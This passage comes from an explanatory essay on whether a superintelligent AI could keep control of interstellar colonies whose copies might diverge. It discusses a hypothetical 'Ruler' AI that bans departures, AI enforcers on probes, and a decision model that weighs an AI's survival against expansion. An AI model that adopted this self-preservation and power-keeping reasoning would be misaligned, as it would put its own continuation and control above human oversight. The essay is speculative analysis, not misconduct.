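The replies to Stone attack several of the assumptions, including that such a disaster is physically possible and that somebody could cause it. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being real, based partly on a survey. Finnveden replies that the survey's figure was for whether vacuum decay is possible at all, and that the figure for whether technology could trigger it was much lower. The formula's near-certainty applies only if the disaster is possible, so the total risk can't be higher than the chance that it is, however many colonies there are.

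The risk per century might also fall over time. If the chance for the whole Galaxy were 1% this century and halved in every later one, the total would never reach 2%. The star systems also might not be independent. A hundred million faithful copies that all refused to run a dangerous experiment, for the same good reason, would be about as safe as one. But if that reason were mistaken, they might all run it. Divergence strengthens Stone's argument because the systems would then make their decisions separately.

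Several commenters think the kind of government Stone wants is achievable. One proposes sending AI monitors with the travellers to enforce the law, much like Forethought's enforcers. A LessWrong commenter argues that a superintelligence would almost certainly control the physical world before anyone settled another star. Stone answers that the first ships might leave earlier, though later, faster ones could probably catch them. Stone also says the "probably" in the title meant just over 50%. Even that seems high, given how little anyone knows about whether such disasters are possible.

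### When does divergence end a singleton?

The colony's desire for metal wouldn't by itself end the singleton, because a singleton can contain agents with quite different goals. If an enforcer at the colony can still stop it from melting the living moon, the singleton survives. Once nobody can stop the colony, the singleton has ended, even if the colony never attacks anyone and happens to leave the moon alone.

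The defender's advantage thus makes war less likely and a singleton harder to restore by force. Wiblin expects the universe to become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. This would be peaceful, but no single agency would be in charge. A treaty could create such an agency if it set up institutions strong enough to stop any member from breaking the treaty. A peace that lasted only because attackers would lose too much would not count as a singleton.

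Bostrom did not say how much values could differ within a singleton based only on shared values. One practical test is whether either part would stop the other if it could. Colonies that only catalogued stars differently would pass, but colonies that disagreed about whether the droplets were alive would fail, even if both still aimed to protect life.

If the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the diverging parts, one singleton would have become two by Bostrom's definition. Expansion can't separate parts of the same galaxy, so they would have to coexist in some other way.

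Whether such a separation counts as a failure of unity depends on what the AI wanted. Two parts that kept the same goal would still be unified in that respect, though they could never confirm it. If their goals diverged, an AI that cared only about its own region would lose nothing, but one that wanted to protect living things everywhere would fail, without ever finding out, wherever the other part destroyed them.

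## Would an AI that wanted to keep control limit its expansion?

An AI that foresaw that its colonies might diverge could keep all its intelligent parts close enough to supervise, and send nothing intelligent enough to rebel to other stars. It would then give up nearly all the matter and energy in the universe, so the choice depends on how likely divergence is and on what the AI wants.

### The case for staying compact

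*Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question first posted on a forum for people who invent fictional worlds, imagines a superintelligence called the Ruler that controls its home civilization. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Work far from the Ruler needs machines that can decide for themselves. The larger, more distant and more complex the work, the more freedom they need.
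2. The Ruler can't be sure that such machines will stay loyal.
3. A disloyal machine of only human-level intelligence could build a superintelligence to rival the Ruler.
4. Encryption might stop an enemy from tampering with messages, but it can't stop jamming. A distant part could lose contact during a war and have to act alone.
5. A colony might bring in almost nothing for hundreds of millions of years, yet it could ruin everything the Ruler already has.

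The Ruler therefore stays near its star, listens for aliens, sends out simple probes and stops everyone else from leaving. It operates only where it can keep watch with machines that have no judgement of their own, which may be a region much smaller than the solar system.

Step 1 follows from the delay for most kinds of work, but step 2 is a conjecture. The post supports it with the unsolved problem of aligning AI and with human experience, such as the saying that power corrupts. But a superintelligence might understand its own copies much better than people understand each other. Step 5 is reasonable for another galaxy but not for a nearby star, because discoveries made there could arrive back within a few centuries.

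Efficiency may be another reason to stay small. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Ćirković, who later defended space colonization against Torres, contrasts an "empire-state" that spreads without limit with a "city-state" that makes the best use of what it has. He argues that beyond some size, delay, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilization less efficient. A civilization also has plenty of energy at home. Fusion in stars releases less than 1% of their mass as energy, and the gravity of a dead star's remnant offers a reserve at least ten times as large. A city-state could still watch the Galaxy through tiny probes.

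Ćirković calls both models oversimplified. His point about delay is a good reason not to spread one mind across several stars, but only the Ruler's distrust rules out owning a second star whose machines work separately.

### Would a central power let anyone leave?

Hanson expects this question to divide our descendants. In his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he supposes that within a few centuries a strong world government restrains population growth, economic competition and changes in values. An independent colony could undo all of this by multiplying without limit, adopting new values and outcompeting industries at home. It would also lower the status of the people in charge.

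The government could try to rule its colonies instead, but they couldn't wait for its approval, and distant colonists couldn't take an equal part in governing without slowing it down. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo the government's success everywhere else. Hanson therefore thinks the authorities would be strongly tempted to ban colonization beyond some manageable limit, while rebels would look for a way past it.

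An AI has no status to protect, but it too could lose everything through one escape. A single escape could also defeat a ban on leaving. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, the country with the strictest limits on leaving, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. With a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year, somebody would probably get out within a million years. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the ban would need a yearly risk of about one in 100 billion. Each colony in a settled galaxy would need a similarly low rate, but an AI that banned leaving would have to achieve it in only one place.

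The speed of light would also help the AI enforce a ban on leaving, since light crosses the planetary part of the solar system in hours and outruns any ship. If a probe left illegally at half the speed of light and the AI fired a laser at it ten hours later, the beam would catch up after another ten hours, though it would still have to hit the probe.

### What staying home would cost

The main argument that an AI would not limit its expansion comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An AI that could build self-replicating probes would need to launch only one that works to gradually settle much of the observable universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth little. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how to run it better. An AI that wanted exactly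 32 paperclips could keep using more resources to check that it had really made 32.

Bostrom's cost estimate includes the probe but not the risk that the probe's descendants will turn against the AI. In a footnote, however, he accepts that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could break it up, just as a world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels. A probe that can found an independent civilization seems to be one of these technologies.

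If the AI leaves the universe unclaimed, another civilization may take it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand at a common speed and stop other grabby civilizations from arising inside their territory. Hanson writes in his post that we will meet some in roughly a billion years if we last that long. He concedes that a civilization that had banned expansion would then be at a great disadvantage, but suspects its government would care more about immediate problems. An AI with plans for billions of years would have to take the danger seriously. Defenders seem to have the advantage when both sides are equally strong, but a single star system would not match the strength of a civilization that owned thousands of galaxies.

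Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a sequel to the essay on interstellar travel, also concludes that the existence of aliens would weaken the case for staying small, because a cautious civilization might have no influence over how others handled dangers to the whole Galaxy. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) argues that anyone who wants to coordinate resources on the largest scales should expand as fast as possible. But its model fits what astronomers see only if such expansion is rare, so the threat from rivals may be small or very distant.

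Staying home also leaves the AI exposed to local disasters. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists flares from a civilization's own star, nearby supernovae and encounters with black holes, among others. These can't spread by themselves, so a civilization with widely separated settlements would survive them. An AI could get some of this protection by leaving a dormant copy at another star, with a simple timer to wake the copy if no signal arrived from home for 1,000 years. But a broken transmitter at home could then wake the copy while the original was still running, creating a second Ruler.

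### Comparing expansion with control

A simple model shows how much the AI's goal matters. Suppose it can stay in one star system or expand to N of them, and let

- a be the chance that a disaster or a rival destroys the home system if the AI has no faithful colonies,
- q be the chance that the colonies diverge, and
- h be the chance that diverged colonies destroy the home system.

Assume that the colonies either all stay faithful or all diverge, that faithful colonies keep the AI safe, and that diverged ones are worth nothing to it. For an AI that wants as many star systems as possible, the expected numbers are

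staying: 1 − a

expanding: (1 − q) × N + q × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

An AI that wants only to survive gains nothing from owning a thousand systems instead of one, so N drops out. Its chances of survival are

staying: 1 − a

expanding: (1 − q) + q × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

The table uses illustrative values of a = 1%, h = 10% and N = 1,000. If the AI stays home, it can expect 0.99 systems and has a 99% chance of survival.

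| Chance that the colonies diverge | Expected systems if it expands | Chance of survival if it expands |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 950 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 94.6% |
| 99% | 11 | 89.2% |

The AI that wants resources should expand in every row, and would do better at home only if divergence were more than 99.99% certain. The AI that wants to survive should expand only if the chance of divergence is below about 9%. In general, expansion makes it safer only if

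(1 − q) × a > q × (1 − a) × h

The left side is the chance that faithful colonies save the AI from destruction, and the right side is the chance that disloyal colonies destroy it when it would have been safe alone. Bostrom's argument corresponds to q = 0, where the right side is zero and both AIs should expand. An AI that valued control for its own sake might count any diverged colony as a total defeat, so h = 1. It should then expand only if the chance of divergence is below 1%.

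The post about the Ruler also accepts that an AI might expand if some final goal outweighed its desire for power and security. An AI with no selfish goals might even release copies of itself to spread goodness, although the copies' different experiences could still lead to what the post calls "healthy confrontation".

For some goals, divergence is worse than a loss of resources. If an AI wants to protect living things, a diverged colony that destroys them works against that goal. Suppose each diverged system did as much harm, by the AI's standards, as a faithful one did good. Then even an AI that wanted as many faithful systems as possible should not expand if the chance of divergence was above 50%. If each diverged system did ten times as much harm, the limit would fall to about 9%.

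Very large numbers can also lead to strange decisions. With 100 billion stars to gain, an AI that only maximized the expected number of faithful systems would expand even if its colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance of staying faithful, because it could still expect 100 of them. Better estimates of q can't settle whether it would be wise to risk the home system on such odds, because that depends on how one should make decisions.

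### A few nearby systems

An AI could expand to a few stars rather than staying at one or settling all of them. If each colony independently has a 1% chance of diverging, the chance that at least one of five diverges is about 5%. With 1,000 colonies, at least one is almost certain to diverge.

A small territory would also let the centre respond before a rebel grew strong. Suppose a colony 10 light-years away changes its goal and begins doubling its resources every 10 years. The centre finds out after 10 years, and a projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes another 11 years to arrive. By then the colony has just over four times its original resources. A colony 50 light-years away would have about 1,500 times its original resources by the time a projectile reached it. But fewer than a dozen other star systems lie within 10 light-years of the Sun. Stone doesn't consider a civilization this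 small a serious option because it would leave almost all the universe's resources unused, though an AI that only wanted to survive might not mind that.

### Bringing the matter home

An AI could also collect distant resources without settling anyone there. Ćirković's city-state might do this at neighbouring stars. Hooper's *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) proposes doing it on a far larger scale, with machines that enclose stars, capture their light and use the energy to drive the stars towards the civilization's centre. By collecting stars from several tens of megaparsecs away (on the order of 100 million light-years), a civilization might increase its available energy several thousand times.

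Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, get a similar figure by a different method. They calculate that a civilization based in a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters, could bring in about 2,700 times the mass already there if its machines spread at nearly the speed of light and could move every kind of matter. If the machines couldn't use diffuse gas or dark matter, the gain would be about a hundredth as large.

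Under these plans, the AI's home is compact but its operations are still spread across great distances. A harvester would be too far away to supervise, and one that changed its goal would already control the power of a star. Stone suggests allowing no independent powers beyond the home system, but machines that rebuild themselves from unfamiliar material need some judgement. Harvesting is therefore safest with simple machines at nearby stars.

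*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that nobody knows how to move stars, and that Sun-like ones last only about ten billion years. It suggests moving the civilization instead, to a rich cluster of galaxies such as Virgo or Coma. There it could move from one dwarf star to another, some of which will shine for up to ten trillion years. An AI that moved as a whole would leave no part behind to diverge from the rest, but it would still have to keep its parts together during the journey.

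### Thinking more slowly or leaving later

An AI could also slow its thinking until the delays seemed short. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilization so wide that a message takes 326 million years to cross it. If its matter lasted 10³⁴ years, its parts could still exchange more than 10²⁵ messages in sequence. They argue that the slowness would hardly matter because so little happens in the far future. A faster rival would still be a danger, so the civilization would need guards that could react quickly and stay loyal without its help.

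Alternatively, the AI could expand widely but settle the rules before the first launch. Forethought suggests waiting until technology is close to its limits, so that the enforcers aboard the probes can be told which dangers to prevent. An enforcer would let a probe leave its star system only if the probe carried a copy of the enforcer. Once the expansion of the universe had cut galaxies off from each other, the enforcers could switch themselves off. However, a bad rule could bind every colony permanently.

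Delaying expansion to prepare would lose very little. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, a thousand years of preparation would put 3,000 galaxies, or 0.000015% of the total, out of reach of our signals. A million years would lose 0.015%. The delay matters much more if a rival is already on its way. Since nobody can renegotiate the plan after launch, Sandberg and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave room for other values in case the original ones are mistaken.

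### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues proposed a much longer wait. Under their *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, advanced civilizations expand early and then lie dormant until the universe is much colder. Computing could then use far less energy, so a civilization might do up to 10³⁰ times as much of it with the same resources. They suggest this as a possible reason we see no aliens.

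The hypothesis assumes extraordinary control over distant parts. The civilization must have solved its coordination problems well enough to count as a singleton, and it must hold its territory against rivals for as long as a trillion years while most of it sleeps. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could last without further contact, especially if they were self-enforcing. Autonomous guards would stop any part from waking early and keep newcomers from wasting resources, for example by banning self-replicating probes.

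Sandberg and colleagues argue that a system that kept adding backups, at a slowly falling rate, could have some chance of surviving forever. Backups protect the guards from breaking down, but they don't keep the guards' goals from changing. Sandberg and colleagues also say it is hard to judge whether coordination on this scale is possible.

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) uses a toy model of civilizations arising across the Galaxy. Most settings produced several culturally connected groups rather than one. A single group formed only if there were many civilizations, they lasted several million years on average, and new ones appeared at most a few million years apart. These civilizations had separate origins, so the model is more relevant to treaties between civilizations than to one AI's control over its own copies.

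An AI that wanted to keep control could wait for the universe to cool without expanding, because computation can use less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. An AI that needed only a large but fixed amount of computing could therefore do it at home, though they warn that an expanding civilization might arrive first.

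Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting until the universe is colder. They argue that a civilization can dispose of the disorder its computers produce in matter it already controls, without needing cold space. Until it has taken over and used up all the matter it can reach, it gains nothing by waiting, and the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take more. If they are right, an AI that wants as much computing as possible has no reason to put its colonies to sleep, and colonies that stay awake and keep learning have every opportunity to drift.
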